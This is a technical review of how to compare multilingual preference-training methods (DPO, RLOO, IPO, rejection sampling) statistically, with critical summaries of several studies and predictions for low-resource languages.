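Judging the two methods directly against each other is also a paired comparison, but correlation between verdicts on translations of the same prompt still increases the standard error. In one such test by Dang and colleagues, RL's win rate across 23 languages was 6.2 points higher than DPO's. That difference is about 4.5 standard errors if all the verdicts are independent. If verdicts on the same prompt correlate at 0.2, it is only 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance at the 5% level.

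For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is harmful, only the prompts on which the two models differ help show whether a difference is real. Suppose a trained model gives eleven more harmful answers than the checkpoint on 315 requests. If 30 answers changed from safe to harmful and 19 changed the other way, the p-value is about 0.12, so chance could easily explain the increase. If only eleven answers changed, all from safe to harmful, the p-value is about 0.001. Both cases can produce the same totals, so a study should publish the result for every prompt.

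Sampling several answers per prompt also reduces noise. Miller gives an example with yes-or-no scores and evenly spread prompt difficulty, in which two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds in this example, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of prompts. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, since that changes the behaviour being tested.

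Simple formulas don't exist for summaries such as the result in the worst language. The bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data, works for these too:

1. Draw 200 source-prompt IDs at random from the original 200, allowing repeats.
2. For each ID drawn, take its verdicts in every language and for every method.
3. Recalculate the summary from these verdicts.
4. Repeat the process 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

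Drawing whole source prompts keeps each prompt's translations together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also keeps paraphrases of a question together this way. It cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. A 95% interval based on such standard errors would contain the true value only 57–76% of the time.

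The same paper compares two samples from one model as a check on its method. A multilingual team can run this check on two sets of answers from the SFT checkpoint. If the net win rate in any language is far from zero, the evaluation is flawed.

### Variation between training runs

All the intervals so far are for particular trained models. They don't include variation between training seeds, so by themselves they can't support a claim about the method.

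Suppose the team trains RL and DPO with three seeds each and compares them seed by seed. RL's average net win rates over DPO are +8, +1 and +6, for a mean of +5 and a standard error of 2.1. Three numbers give a poor estimate of the spread, so the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. It runs from −4 to +14, which includes zero, so the team can't yet say RL is better.

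Pooling the spread between seeds across all six trained arms would reduce the multiplier to about 2.2. This assumes that every method varies equally, which may be false. Li reports a standard deviation of 0.22 points for IPO and 1.77 for KTO with three seeds each. Those estimates are also rough. DPO's standard deviation was 0.61 with three seeds and 2.27 with five in a separate experiment on the same model size.

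To get the total error, the team can add the squares of the errors from prompts and from seeds, then take the square root. If the prompt error is 2.2 points and the seed error is 2.1, the total is 3.0. This slightly overestimates the error, because both parts include the randomness in the sampled answers.

Changing the random seed used in training can shift scores as much as changing the test examples. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, measured both effects for models that find names in text. When they fine-tuned a separate model on each dataset, changing the seed moved scores by 1.2 to 1.6 points on average (one standard deviation), and resampling the test set moved them by 1.2 to 1.4. Training on all the datasets together reduced the seed variation to between 0.6 and 0.8. These models were older and much smaller than today's assistants, so the exact figures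 may not carry over.

### Too many tests

Four methods make six pairs, so testing each pair on three qualities in twelve languages takes 6 × 3 × 12 = 216 tests. Even if all the methods were equally good, about eleven of these tests would have p-values below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0002. To be significant, a difference then has to be about 3.7 standard errors from zero. With 200 prompts in a language, this requires an observed lead of 24 points, instead of 13 for a single test. The correction can change conclusions even in studies with fewer tests. In Li's tests of 19 variants against DPO, ORPO's lead of 4.1 points had a p-value of 0.013, which is below 0.05 but above the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

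Two other corrections are less strict. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/216, the next with 0.05/215 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It protects against false positives as well as Bonferroni does and never finds fewer differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the differences it reports, so it suits a search for languages to examine further. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies either method to every pair of models.

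Planning fewer comparisons is better still. In the twelve-language design, the team could name three main comparisons before training: RL, IPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning, each against DPO on the model's own samples. Each would use the net win rate averaged over all the languages, and the corrected significance threshold would be 0.017. With 500 prompts per language and a correlation of 0.2, an observed lead of about five points would be significant, before allowing for variation between seeds. A lead in one language would have to reach about 15 points to be significant after correction for all 216 tests. The team can still publish the other tests, but should label them exploratory and check any surprising result on new prompts.

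A non-significant result doesn't show that two methods are equal. To claim that DPO and IPO perform about the same, the team should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say five points. An interval from −2 to +3 then supports the claim, while one from −8 to +12 is too wide to support it or rule it out.

### Pooling the languages in one model

A hierarchical model offers a middle way between one average and twelve separate results. It assumes that a method's true gains in different languages vary around a common mean μ with standard deviation τ. The estimate for each language is then

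estimate = μ + [τ²/(τ² + SE²)] · (observed gain − μ)

This formula pulls noisier results further towards the mean, which was 16.4 points for Dang and colleagues' RL model. Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance gives 7.4² − 6.6² ≈ 11, so τ is about 3.3 and the weight is about 0.2. The estimate for Hindi falls from 36 to about 20 points, and French rises from 7 to about 14.5. This simple version treats the languages' errors as independent. If the languages shared prompts, sampling error would account for less of the spread between them, so the pull would be weaker.

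Pulling estimates towards the mean can also hide a real failure. If a method harms Swahili and helps eleven other languages, the pooled estimate may remove most of the Swahili loss as if it were noise. Giving languages with weak starting performance their own mean reduces this risk, but three or four languages are too few to estimate that mean precisely. The team should therefore show the raw results beside the pooled ones.

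Claims about untested languages need more caution. Sälevä and colleagues compared six models on 61 datasets covering 51 languages. With the datasets fixed, 13 of the 15 differences between models were more than two standard errors from zero. When they repeatedly drew ten datasets at random, only eight of the 15 were. Part of that drop comes from using fewer datasets, but a team testing twelve languages has a similarly small sample. It can say which method did better in those languages, but should be less confident about others.

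### Choosing a summary

Even without noise, the better method can depend on how the team summarizes the languages. These are invented net win rates against the SFT checkpoint, with Bengali and Swahili as the lower-resource group:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| English | +30 | −1 |
| Spanish | +28 | −2 |
| Russian | +26 | +12 |
| Chinese | +24 | +11 |
| Bengali | +2 | +20 |
| Swahili | −8 | +22 |
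| **Plain average** | **+17.0** | +10.3 |
| **Average of the two resource levels** | +12.0 | **+13.0** |
| **Worst language** | −8 | **−2** |
| **Languages made worse** | **1** | 2 |

Method A has the higher simple average because four of the six languages are high-resource. Method B is slightly ahead when each resource level gets equal weight. Its worst result is also better than method A's, but it slightly reduces performance in more languages.

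This happens with real models too. Sälevä and colleagues simulated repeated tests of four models on multilingual question answering. Clarus-7B ranked above Gemma 2 9B in 75.5% of the simulations by the arithmetic mean, but Gemma ranked higher in 94.9% by the geometric mean, which penalizes very low scores more heavily. (The geometric mean doesn't work for net win rates, because they can be negative.)

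The plain average is a reasonable summary if every language matters equally. A company might instead weight languages by their number of users, and a public body might care most about the language with the worst results. The team should choose its main summary before seeing the results and publish the others beside it.

Noise can distort both the result for the worst language and the count of languages a method makes worse. If a method's true gain were ten points in all twelve languages, testing 500 independent prompts in each would still give a lowest result of about three points on average. To avoid this bias, the team can use half the prompts to find the worst language and the other half to measure the result there. It should also count a language as clearly worse only if its whole interval is below zero. With 500 prompts, even method A's −8 in Swahili would narrowly miss that standard.

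### Keeping the three qualities apart

Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness should be scored separately. If the team subtracts the attack success rate from the net win rate, a ten-point gain in helpfulness cancels out a ten-point rise in harmful answers, which few people would accept. The choice of units also sets the weights by accident. Replacing the net win rate with a win rate that counts ties as half a win halves every difference in helpfulness, so the merged score could rank two methods differently even though their answers haven't changed.

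A team that has to pick one method could, for example, reject any that raises the attack success rate or the share of false answers by more than three percentage points, then choose the most helpful of the rest. With 315 harmful requests in a language and an attack success rate near 20%, an unpaired difference between two methods has a margin of error of about six points, so the team would need more requests or a paired test to enforce a three-point limit.

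### What a report must state

- the starting checkpoint, the reward model and the judge, with versions, and how accurate the last two are in each language
- the source of the training responses, the compute and the number of tuning trials for each arm
- the number of source prompts, which languages share them, and how many answers each model gave per prompt
- wins, ties and losses in each language, with intervals that keep translations of a prompt together
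- the number of seeds, what each seed changed, and the result of every run
- which comparisons and summaries the team chose in advance, how many tests it ran in all, and how it corrected for them
- the plain average, the average at each resource level, the worst language and the number of languages clearly made worse
- helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, with wrong refusals and declined answers
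- any language or run left out, and the reason
- where readers can find the verdict on every prompt

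## What multilingual comparisons have found

Okapi, released in 2023, was an early attempt to use RLHF in many languages. According to Dang and colleagues, its developers started from open multilingual models such as BLOOMZ and trained a separate version for each of 26 non-English languages. They translated an English instruction dataset, had the model answer the prompts, translated its answers back into English and asked ChatGPT to rank them. Back-translation can hide faults because a clumsy answer may become fluent English.

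Models without any preference training, including Cohere's open model Aya 23 8B, later outperformed Okapi. Dang and colleagues suspect that poor translated data held Okapi back. But Aya 23 8B also had different pretraining and SFT, so its lead over Okapi is weak evidence against RLHF itself.

### DPO against RLOO in 23 languages

The main multilingual comparison of DPO with RLHF is the 2024 study by Dang and colleagues. They started from Aya 23 8B, which had been through SFT in 23 languages, and used RLOO as their RLHF method. They trained on about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and on machine translations of those prompts into the other 22 languages.

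They trained both methods on four mixtures of these prompts. One was English only. Another had 10,000 prompts each in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. A third spread 50,000 prompts over all 23 languages, or about 2,200 per language, and the largest had 10,000 per language. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model with Aya 23 8B on 200 prompts per language. These are the averages over 23 languages:

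| Training languages | Prompts | DPO win rate | RLOO win rate | RLOO's lead | RLOO against DPO directly, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50,000 | 43.3% | 46.4% | 3.1 | +4.0 |
| Five | 50,000 | 43.8% | 54.4% | 10.6 | +12.6 |
| All 23 | 50,000 | 47.0% | 54.0% | 7.0 | +9.1 |
| All 23 | 230,000 | 50.2% | 53.4% | 3.2 | +6.2 |

Every model won more often than it lost against Aya 23 8B, including those with win rates below 50%, because some comparisons were ties. RLOO did better than DPO on all four mixtures. If verdicts on translations of the same prompt correlate at 0.2, RLOO's lead over DPO in direct comparisons at 50,000 prompts is about 3.9 standard errors with five languages and 2.8 with 23, but the English-only lead is just 1.3. These figures don't include variation between training seeds. The study gives one result per mixture, and many runs took up to five days on eight H100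 GPUs, so repeating them would have been expensive.

RLOO's lead was larger on a summarization test in 15 languages. With 50,000 prompts in 23 languages, the RLOO model won 70.7% of comparisons with Aya 23 8B and the DPO model won 53.0%. The best DPO model averaged 234 tokens and the best RLOO model 171, so a judge's preference for longer summaries is unlikely to explain RLOO's lead. The DPO summaries may, however, have been too long.

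Both methods also helped in languages missing from the preference data. After English-only training, the net win rate in the other 22 languages was +2.0 for DPO and about +7 for RLOO. After training on five languages, it was +3.8 for DPO and +19.4 for RLOO in the remaining 18. The overall averages imply that RLOO's net win rate in the five training languages was about +16, so it did at least as well in the other 18. But Aya 23 8B had already been through SFT in all 23 languages, so the result may not hold for a language that is rare in the model's training data.

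DPO's English win rate fell from 52.0% with English-only training to 44.5% with training on 23 languages, while RLOO's rose from 47.5% to 53.0%. Dang and colleagues conclude that DPO is more prone than RLOO to interference between languages. But the number of English training prompts also fell, from 50,000 to about 2,200, and with only 200 test prompts, a change of this size could be noise.

Increasing the number of prompts from 50,000 to 230,000 raised DPO's average win rate by 3.2 points, while RLOO's fell by 0.6. RLOO got much worse after half an epoch (half a pass through the data) on the largest mixture, so its reported score comes from an early checkpoint, after about 115,000 prompts. The RLOO run on the smaller 23-language mixture went through its 50,000 prompts twice, so the two RLOO models had about the same amount of training.

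Dang and colleagues suggest that the decline came from overoptimization, with RLOO training exploiting the reward model on prompts and in languages where it was vulnerable. This is plausible, but they don't report reward and judged quality for each language during training. Their explanation would have much stronger support if reward kept rising in the languages where quality fell.

Results in single languages are less reliable. On the largest mixture, RLOO's net win rate against Aya 23 8B was higher than DPO's in 15 languages, lower in seven and equal in Italian. The widest gap was in Spanish, where RLOO scored 19.0 points and DPO scored −10.5. In English, DPO scored 26.5 points and RLOO 18.0, yet RLOO was 15.0 points ahead when GPT-4 Turbo compared the two directly. With 200 prompts, which method comes out ahead can depend on which model it is compared against.

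### Where the training responses came from

The same reward model labelled the DPO pairs and scored the RLOO samples, which removes one possible confound, but the two methods learned from different responses. For each DPO pair, Cohere's Command model answered the prompt in English and a translation program put the answer into the target language, while Command R+, which had more multilingual training, answered directly in the target language. The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time.

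Dang and colleagues designed the pairs this way to steer the model away from translated-sounding text. But DPO could fit about nine in ten non-English pairs just by learning to avoid such text, which would improve Aya 23 8B's answers little if the model already rarely wrote that way. RLOO could not rely on this difference because it compared two answers the model had just written to the same prompt.

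The results fit this explanation only in part. With the English-only mixture, which contained no translated answers, RLOO's average lead was just 3.1 points, and DPO won the direct comparison in English by nine points. Adding four more languages raised RLOO's average win rate by 8.0 points and DPO's by 0.5, which widened RLOO's lead to 10.6 points. But the lead shrank to 7.0 points with the 23-language mixture, which had an even larger share of translated answers. Translated answers can't be the whole explanation, unless the extra languages helped DPO in some other way.

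The tuning also leaves some doubt. The study lists the same four learning rates and three values of beta (0.05, 0.1 and 0.5) for DPO and RLOO. DPO's final beta was 0.5, the largest listed, so a larger one might have worked better. RLOO's final beta was 0.01, which isn't on the list.

### DPO against rejection-sampling fine-tuning

In their 2026 study *CROCO*, Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of mixed sources by having the same model write both answers in each pair. They used two post-trained models, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B, and translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Each model then wrote 64 answers to each prompt in each language, and Skywork's reward model scored them.

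For DPO, the chosen response was the highest-scoring answer, and the rejected response was the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average for that prompt. Earlier work in English had found that such an answer was more useful for training than the lowest-scoring one. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning used only the highest-scoring answer. Another arm used ordinary SFT on the answers in the original dataset, translated where necessary.

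They trained each model once per language and once on all seven languages together. The table shows the average change on EuroEval, the suite of reading, knowledge and reasoning tests, calculated from the results for each language:

| Model | Training | SFT on dataset answers | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aya-3B | One language at a time | −4.9 | −6.1 | 0.0 |
| aya-3B | All seven together | −7.5 | −7.4 | +0.1 |
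| EuroLLM-9B | One language at a time | −3.1 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| EuroLLM-9B | All seven together | −6.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 |

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning made aya-3B worse in every language. It also lowered EuroLLM-9B's scores in most languages, but raised its Italian score by 5.0 points after joint training. DPO never lowered a score by more than 1.3 points. It improved EuroLLM-9B in ten of 14 cases (seven languages, each with separate and joint training) and aya-3B in seven. The paper's text gives a higher count for aya-3B than its table shows. DPO changed aya-3B's scores by at most 0.6 points, which is closer to no change than to an improvement.

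Some of the larger changes in average score come from a single test. DPO's biggest gain was 3.6 points in Italian, almost all of it from a 9.4-point increase on one knowledge test. After separate training in Spanish, the model lost 10.3 points on a set of exam questions but improved on the other three tests. Changes of this size make an average over three or four tests unreliable.

DPO's advantage over rejection-sampling fine-tuning may be partly due to the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁴ for both kinds of fine-tuning and 5 × 10⁻⁶, 40 times lower, for DPO. They chose these rates after a sweep, but a high learning rate is a common cause of forgetting, and aya-3B lost about as much from training on its own best answers as from training on the dataset's. Its own answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.1, so the model was already very likely to give them. It would be surprising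 if training on them at a low learning rate did this much damage. Running rejection-sampling fine-tuning at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a few rates in between would show how much of the gap is due to the method.

The gains carried over slightly to languages outside the preference data. After joint training, DPO raised EuroLLM-9B's average by 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning raised the Norwegian and Portuguese averages by 0.1 points each and lowered the Swedish average by 0.3.

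Translating the prompts may not have been necessary. When Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on English alone, its average over the six other languages rose by 0.4 points, compared with 0.9 after training in each target language. Excluding Italian from the average, English-only training produced the larger gain, 0.6 points compared with 0.3. By contrast, Dang and colleagues found that adding other languages helped a lot with RLOO, but knowledge tests and win rates measure different things.

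### Win rates under two judges

To measure helpfulness, Zhang and colleagues compared the jointly trained DPO models with their starting models on m-ArenaHard 2.1. They controlled the win rates for length and counted a tie as half a win, so 50% means no change. The two judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Magistral Small, gave quite different pictures:

| Model | Judge | Average of seven languages | Lowest | Highest |
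|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | Qwen | 56.2% | Danish, 53.8% | Dutch, 58.4% |
| EuroLLM-9B | Magistral | 54.2% | Danish, 51.1% | English, 56.9% |
| aya-3B | Qwen | 61.0% | English, 55.5% | Dutch, 66.3% |
| aya-3B | Magistral | 51.8% | English, 47.4% | Spanish, 54.9% |

EuroLLM-9B improved in every language with both judges. For aya-3B, most of the gain disappeared with Magistral as judge, and the win rate was slightly below 50% in Danish and English. Magistral was the less accurate judge on M-RewardBench, and random errors would pull its win rates towards 50%. The Qwen judge, however, may share some of the reward model's biases, because both build on Qwen models. Either could explain the difference, and the study had no human evaluation to settle the question.

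Comparisons of the trained models with larger Gemma 3 models also varied by judge. With Qwen as the judge, DPO narrowed the gap in most languages for EuroLLM-9B and in all seven for aya-3B. With Magistral, there was an improvement only in English.

Some of the improvement might come from models learning to reply in the language of the prompt. In joint training, the two answers in a pair could be in different languages, and the prompt was in the same language as the chosen answer, so a model could fit such a pair by matching the prompt's language. When the researchers put the prompt in the rejected answer's language instead, EuroEval scores fell in six of the seven languages, by as much as 4.7 points in French. Knowing how often each model used the right language would help.

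Zhang and colleagues ran a separate test in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, training EuroLLM-9B on one language at a time. This is the only part of the study that compares DPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on open-ended answers. With Qwen as judge, DPO beat the starting model in all four languages and had a higher win rate against it than either kind of fine-tuning. DPO's win rate was highest in Galician and Welsh and lowest in Irish. When the opponent was Gemma 3 12B, however, DPO did better than the starting model only in Galician and Maltese.

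These results are encouraging for low-resource languages, but all four are European languages in Latin script, and the learning rates differed here too.

### Training on another model's answers

Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM-9B on answers written by aya-3B instead of its own. This hurt rejection-sampling fine-tuning much more than DPO. When they trained one language at a time, the average change on EuroEval fell from −0.8 to −4.7 for rejection sampling and from +0.7 to +0.1 for DPO. When they trained all seven languages together, it fell from 0.0 to −6.8 for rejection sampling and from +0.4 to +0.2 for DPO. In Danish, DPO did better with aya-3B's answers than with EuroLLM-9B's own.

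The loss functions may explain why DPO was less affected. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the kept answer, including tokens that reflect patterns typical of the weaker model that wrote it. DPO compares two answers, and if the same model wrote both, many of those patterns appear in both and largely cancel out.

The experiment can't distinguish the effect of a model writing its own answers from the effect of answer quality, because aya-3B is a much smaller model and probably wrote worse answers. The paper nevertheless concludes that whether the model wrote the answers itself matters, regardless of their quality. Training on samples from a stronger model, with everything else the same, would separate the two effects. The paper reports only EuroEval scores for this experiment, so another model's answers could still have reduced the gain in helpfulness.

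### Online against offline training

The two studies seem to disagree about online training. Dang and colleagues found that online RLOO beat offline DPO, while Zhang and colleagues found that online DPO did not. For online DPO, EuroLLM-9B wrote 16 new answers per prompt during training, and the same Skywork reward model scored them. On the Danish tests in EuroEval, offline DPO was about 0.6 points above the starting model after 200 steps and stayed there. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and was less stable.

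Zhang and colleagues blame a feedback loop. The policy learns what the reward model scores highly, writes more of it and is rewarded again, so any bias in the reward model grows. This resembles Dang and colleagues' explanation for RLOO's decline on their largest mixture. But the evidence is a difference of less than one point in one language with one online method, and Zhang and colleagues call the result suggestive.

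The studies also measured different things. RLOO led in win rates on open-ended answers, whereas the Danish experiment used only reading, language and knowledge tests. On similar tests, Dang and colleagues also found offline DPO slightly ahead, by 0.5 points on multilingual knowledge questions and 1.0 on school mathematics. Neither study shows a large effect on these tests. Nobody has published win rates for the online model in the Danish experiment.

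Even if the disagreement is real, both results could be right because the responses came from different sources. Dang and colleagues compared RLOO on the model's own answers with DPO on answers from two other models, one set of which was translated. In the Danish experiment, offline DPO already used the model's own answers, so online training could only replace them with newer ones. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from training a model on its own answers, and refreshing them adds little.

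This is the leading explanation, though the studies differ in several other ways:

| | Dang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Online method | RLOO | Online DPO |
| Offline DPO answers | Two other models, one answer usually translated | The starting model itself |
| Starting model | SFT only | Already post-trained |
| Weights trained | All | Small added weights (LoRA) |
| Languages in the online test | 23 | Danish |
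| Measure | Win rates | Reading, language and knowledge tests |

One experiment could decide between these explanations. It would start every arm from the same SFT checkpoint, with the same prompts and reward model, and train five versions:

1. DPO on pairs with one translated answer and one direct answer, both from other models
2. DPO on pairs of direct answers from one other model
3. DPO on the checkpoint's own answers, sampled once
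4. DPO on the model's own answers, sampled anew throughout training
5. RLOO

The versions change one main thing at a time: first the translated responses, then the source of the responses, then how fresh they are, and finally the algorithm. If the third version comes close to RLOO, the source of the responses explains most of the lead Dang and colleagues found. If the gap closes only at the fourth version, fresh samples matter. If RLOO is still well ahead of the fourth version, the algorithm itself is better. The twelve-language design already includes RLOO and DPO with two sources of responses, so it would need two more arms, or 30 more runs. The team should report both win rates and ability test results for every arm.

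*MAPO* (2024), a study of mathematical reasoning, comes close to part of this design because it used one score for both PPO and DPO. The score is the probability that a translation model gives to the English solution, given the solution in another language. PPO maximizes this score directly, while DPO learns from every pair of sampled solutions, so eight solutions give 28 pairs. The score rewards agreement with the English solution even when that solution is wrong, and it doesn't measure helpfulness. But the study shows that giving both methods the same scorer and similar responses is practical.

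### Best-of-n at answer time

There is less evidence on multilingual best-of-n sampling. *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation* (2025) addresses it most directly and, as its title indicates, finds a benefit from drawing several answers. Other recent work covers reasoning tasks, where a program can check answers, and gives some idea of what sampling could achieve with a good enough reward model.

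*Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) measures Pass@12 on school mathematics problems in 17 low-resource African languages, including Amharic, Ewe and Zulu. Pass@12 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 12 attempts. It is an upper limit for best-of-12, in which a reward model picks one of those attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being right, Pass@12 is 72%, but picking an attempt at random gives 10%. How much of that difference best-of-12 can recover depends on how well the reward model ranks answers in the language.

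Pass@12 also generally rose when the researchers increased the answer limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, more reliably for larger models. Their self-distillation method, in which a model learns from a copy of itself, had a higher average than both the untrained model and GRPO at every model size and limit. Training therefore improved the pool of answers from which best-of-n could choose, so a team could use both together.

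Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer*, tested two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models in high- and low-resource languages with Latin script. The benefit from extra computation at answer time varied considerably by language. In low-resource languages, the models' early reasoning steps were also less consistent across attempts. Varied attempts could help best-of-n, since one of them may be right, but only if the reward model scores that one highest. Taking the most common answer, which needs no reward model, would probably work less well there.

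Zhang and colleagues had 64 scored answers per prompt in seven languages but used them only for training. If they had also generated and scored 64 answers to each test prompt, a judge could have compared the best one with DPO's answer. This would have shown more directly whether training was worthwhile.

### The missing comparison with IPO

No multilingual study of helpfulness appears to include IPO, and none appears to compare all four methods. The only multilingual results for IPO come from the safety tests by Zhao and colleagues, where it did somewhat worse than DPO on one model and about as well on the other. In English, controlled studies found little difference between DPO and IPO when researchers tuned both.

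It is reasonable to predict a small difference in other languages too. IPO might have an advantage when labels are noisy, because its target margin limits how far a single wrong label can push the model. That would matter most where the reward model makes many mistakes. However, IPO wouldn't have solved the problem with the translated answers in the study by Dang and colleagues, because it learns from the same margin as DPO and could take the same shortcut.

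Testing this would take fairly little work. Zhang and colleagues trained with TRL, which already includes the IPO loss, and another team could reuse their method of building pairs without generating new data for the IPO arm. That team would have to tune beta separately for IPO and use several seeds.

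## What to expect on low-resource languages

Few studies have tested preference training in languages where text, preference data and evaluation tools are all scarce, so most of this section consists of predictions. Each prediction comes with a result that would refute it.

### RLHF: early gains, then a risk of decline

If the reward model's errors are random, they only slow reinforcement learning down. If scores and true quality have a correlation of 0.2 across a model's Swahili answers, raising the average score by one standard deviation raises quality by about 0.2 standard deviations. Quality falls only if some bad answers reliably score too high, because training will eventually make them common. For example, a reward model that handles Swahili poorly might give high scores to any long answer with a numbered list.

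Early gains are still likely, because even a weak reward model can detect some large improvements, such as answering a Swahili prompt in Swahili instead of English. The decline should come later, once the policy has made the easy improvements.

The closest multilingual evidence is the RLOO run by Dang and colleagues that got worse after half a pass through its largest dataset. *CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests label quality more directly, although with DPO. In each of five rounds, a model wrote four answers to each prompt, scored them itself, and trained on the best and worst. From the second round on, one version trained only on the half of the pairs with the largest score gaps, and another only on the half with the smallest gaps, where wrong labels are most likely.

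With Gemma 2 2B, the average win rate against the starting model was 57.8% after the first round. By the fifth round, it had risen to 61.8% with the large-gap pairs and fallen to 40.9% with the small-gap pairs. With the stronger Llama 3 8B, the win rate rose from 57.6% to 70.6% with large-gap pairs and stayed at about 57% with small-gap pairs. Repeated training on small-gap pairs, whose labels are doubtful, therefore seems to harm a weaker model more. But the ten languages, which include French, Chinese and Arabic, are mostly well-resourced, so this is only indirect evidence about Swahili.

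A team could test the prediction by comparing RL checkpoints at several KL divergences in Spanish and Swahili. If the reward model ranks only 60% of Swahili pairs correctly and native speakers still prefer each later checkpoint to the one before, the prediction is wrong. If quality falls at the same point in both languages, the reward model's weakness in Swahili is not the cause.

### Fluency with a disfluent reward model

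A reward model that writes a language badly can still help train a model that writes it well. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) showed this for Norwegian in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*. They started from NorMistral 11B, which had extensive pretraining on Norwegian, and taught it to follow instructions using only 1,000 English examples. They then trained it with a method related to RLOO. The policy wrote eight answers to each translated prompt, and the reward model, Mistral Nemo 12B, scored them using an English reference answer.

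The comparison model was the same checkpoint fine-tuned on Norwegian translations of the reference answers. Five native speakers judged which of two answers was more fluent, across 100 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the RL model won 67.5% of comparisons against the model trained on translations and 91.8% against Mistral Nemo, which had supplied the scores used to train the RL model.

The result held when Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight other scoring models. They measured fluency with an automatic evaluator that had agreed with the native speakers on 85.5% of the pairs where the speakers had a preference. The scoring models' own fluency ranged from 39% to 84%, but every trained policy reached 92–94%. The correlation between a scoring model's fluency and that of the policy trained with it was only 0.07.

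The policy probably stayed fluent because it learned only from its own answers, which were fluent to begin with. Even a little translated text made it less fluent. When the team translated the 1,000 English examples into Norwegian before using them, the final fluency score dropped from 94.2% to 91.0%.

However, Norwegian is only moderately low-resource. It has about five million speakers and lacks human-written instruction data, but it has its own pretrained models. All eight scoring models also answered at least 86% of questions correctly on a Norwegian reading test. By contrast, a reward model that prefers unsafe answers in Bodo can't tell which answer is better. The Norwegian result therefore suggests that a reward model needs to understand a language but doesn't need to write it well.

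The study also compared RL only with SFT on translations, so both the algorithm and the source of the answers differed. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and own-sample DPO also train on the model's own answers, so they might preserve fluency just as well as RL. This prediction would be refuted if native speakers found the outputs of own-sample DPO clearly less fluent than those of RL from the same checkpoint.

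### Rejection sampling: limited by the model's own answers

If a share p of a model's answers to a prompt are good and the samples are independent, the chance that n samples include at least one good answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sample has a 30% chance of being good, four samples include at least one good answer 76% of the time. If the chance is 2%, four samples include one only 8% of the time, and 64 samples include one 73% of the time. A rejection-sampling budget that works well in Spanish may therefore rarely yield a good answer in Swahili.

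The reward model must then recognise the good answer, which is harder when there are many bad ones to confuse it with. Suppose scores for good and bad answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, and a good answer outscores a bad one 75% of the time. The table shows how often best-of-n returns a good answer:

| Good answers among samples | n | At least one good answer in the batch | Good answer returned |
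|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64 | 73% | 12% |
| 30% | 4 | 76% | 51% |

In both rows, a good answer is about equally likely to be available, but the reward model picks it far more often in the second. If the reward model's accuracy drops to 55%, the 12% in the first row falls to about 3%, which is hardly better than picking at random.

If the errors are random, best-of-n should do no worse than the SFT checkpoint. Fine-tuning on the selected answers is riskier because SFT raises the probability of all of them, and in the first row 88% of them are bad.

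There will probably be a small gain at answer time and little or no gain from fine-tuning, but there is little direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that rejection-sampling fine-tuning did worse than DPO in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, though the learning rates differed.

Before any training, a native speaker can estimate p, the share of the model's answers that are good, by rating four answers to each of 100 prompts. If only a few of those 400 answers are good and the reward model is barely better than chance, best-of-64 should produce little gain in that language. A large gain would contradict this prediction.

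### DPO: losses in Swahili and Bengali

The clearest warning about DPO comes from Lee and colleagues, who used translated preference pairs to train three models. For each target language, they trained on pairs in that language and in English. GPT-5 then compared the result with the SFT model on 805 questions. These are DPO's win rates, where 50% means no change:

| Model | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
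|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.5% | 58.9% | 55.4% | 38.1% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.4% | 60.4% | 66.0% | 47.0% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.1% | 58.5% | 52.9% | 27.3% | 24.6% |

DPO helped all three models in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean, but all three scored below SFT in Swahili and Bengali. The paper singles out Llama 3 in Bengali, but Mistral did worse than Llama 3 in both languages. With 805 questions, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so only one of the six losses, Llama 3's 47.0% in Swahili, is compatible with no change. An external reward model rated Llama 3's Swahili answers slightly higher after DPO.

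The training damaged the models only in the languages they wrote badly. After training on Swahili and English pairs, or on Bengali and English pairs, all three models still beat their SFT versions in English, with win rates of 52–58%.

Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to unstable optimization in languages where the model has a weak foundation, which is plausible, but their study can't separate this from other causes. The answers were machine translations, the labels came from the English originals, and all runs used the same learning rate. The DPO arm also included an SFT loss on the translated chosen answers. If it used the same weighting as their own method, SFT accounted for 80% of the loss, so some of the damage could come from imitating translations.

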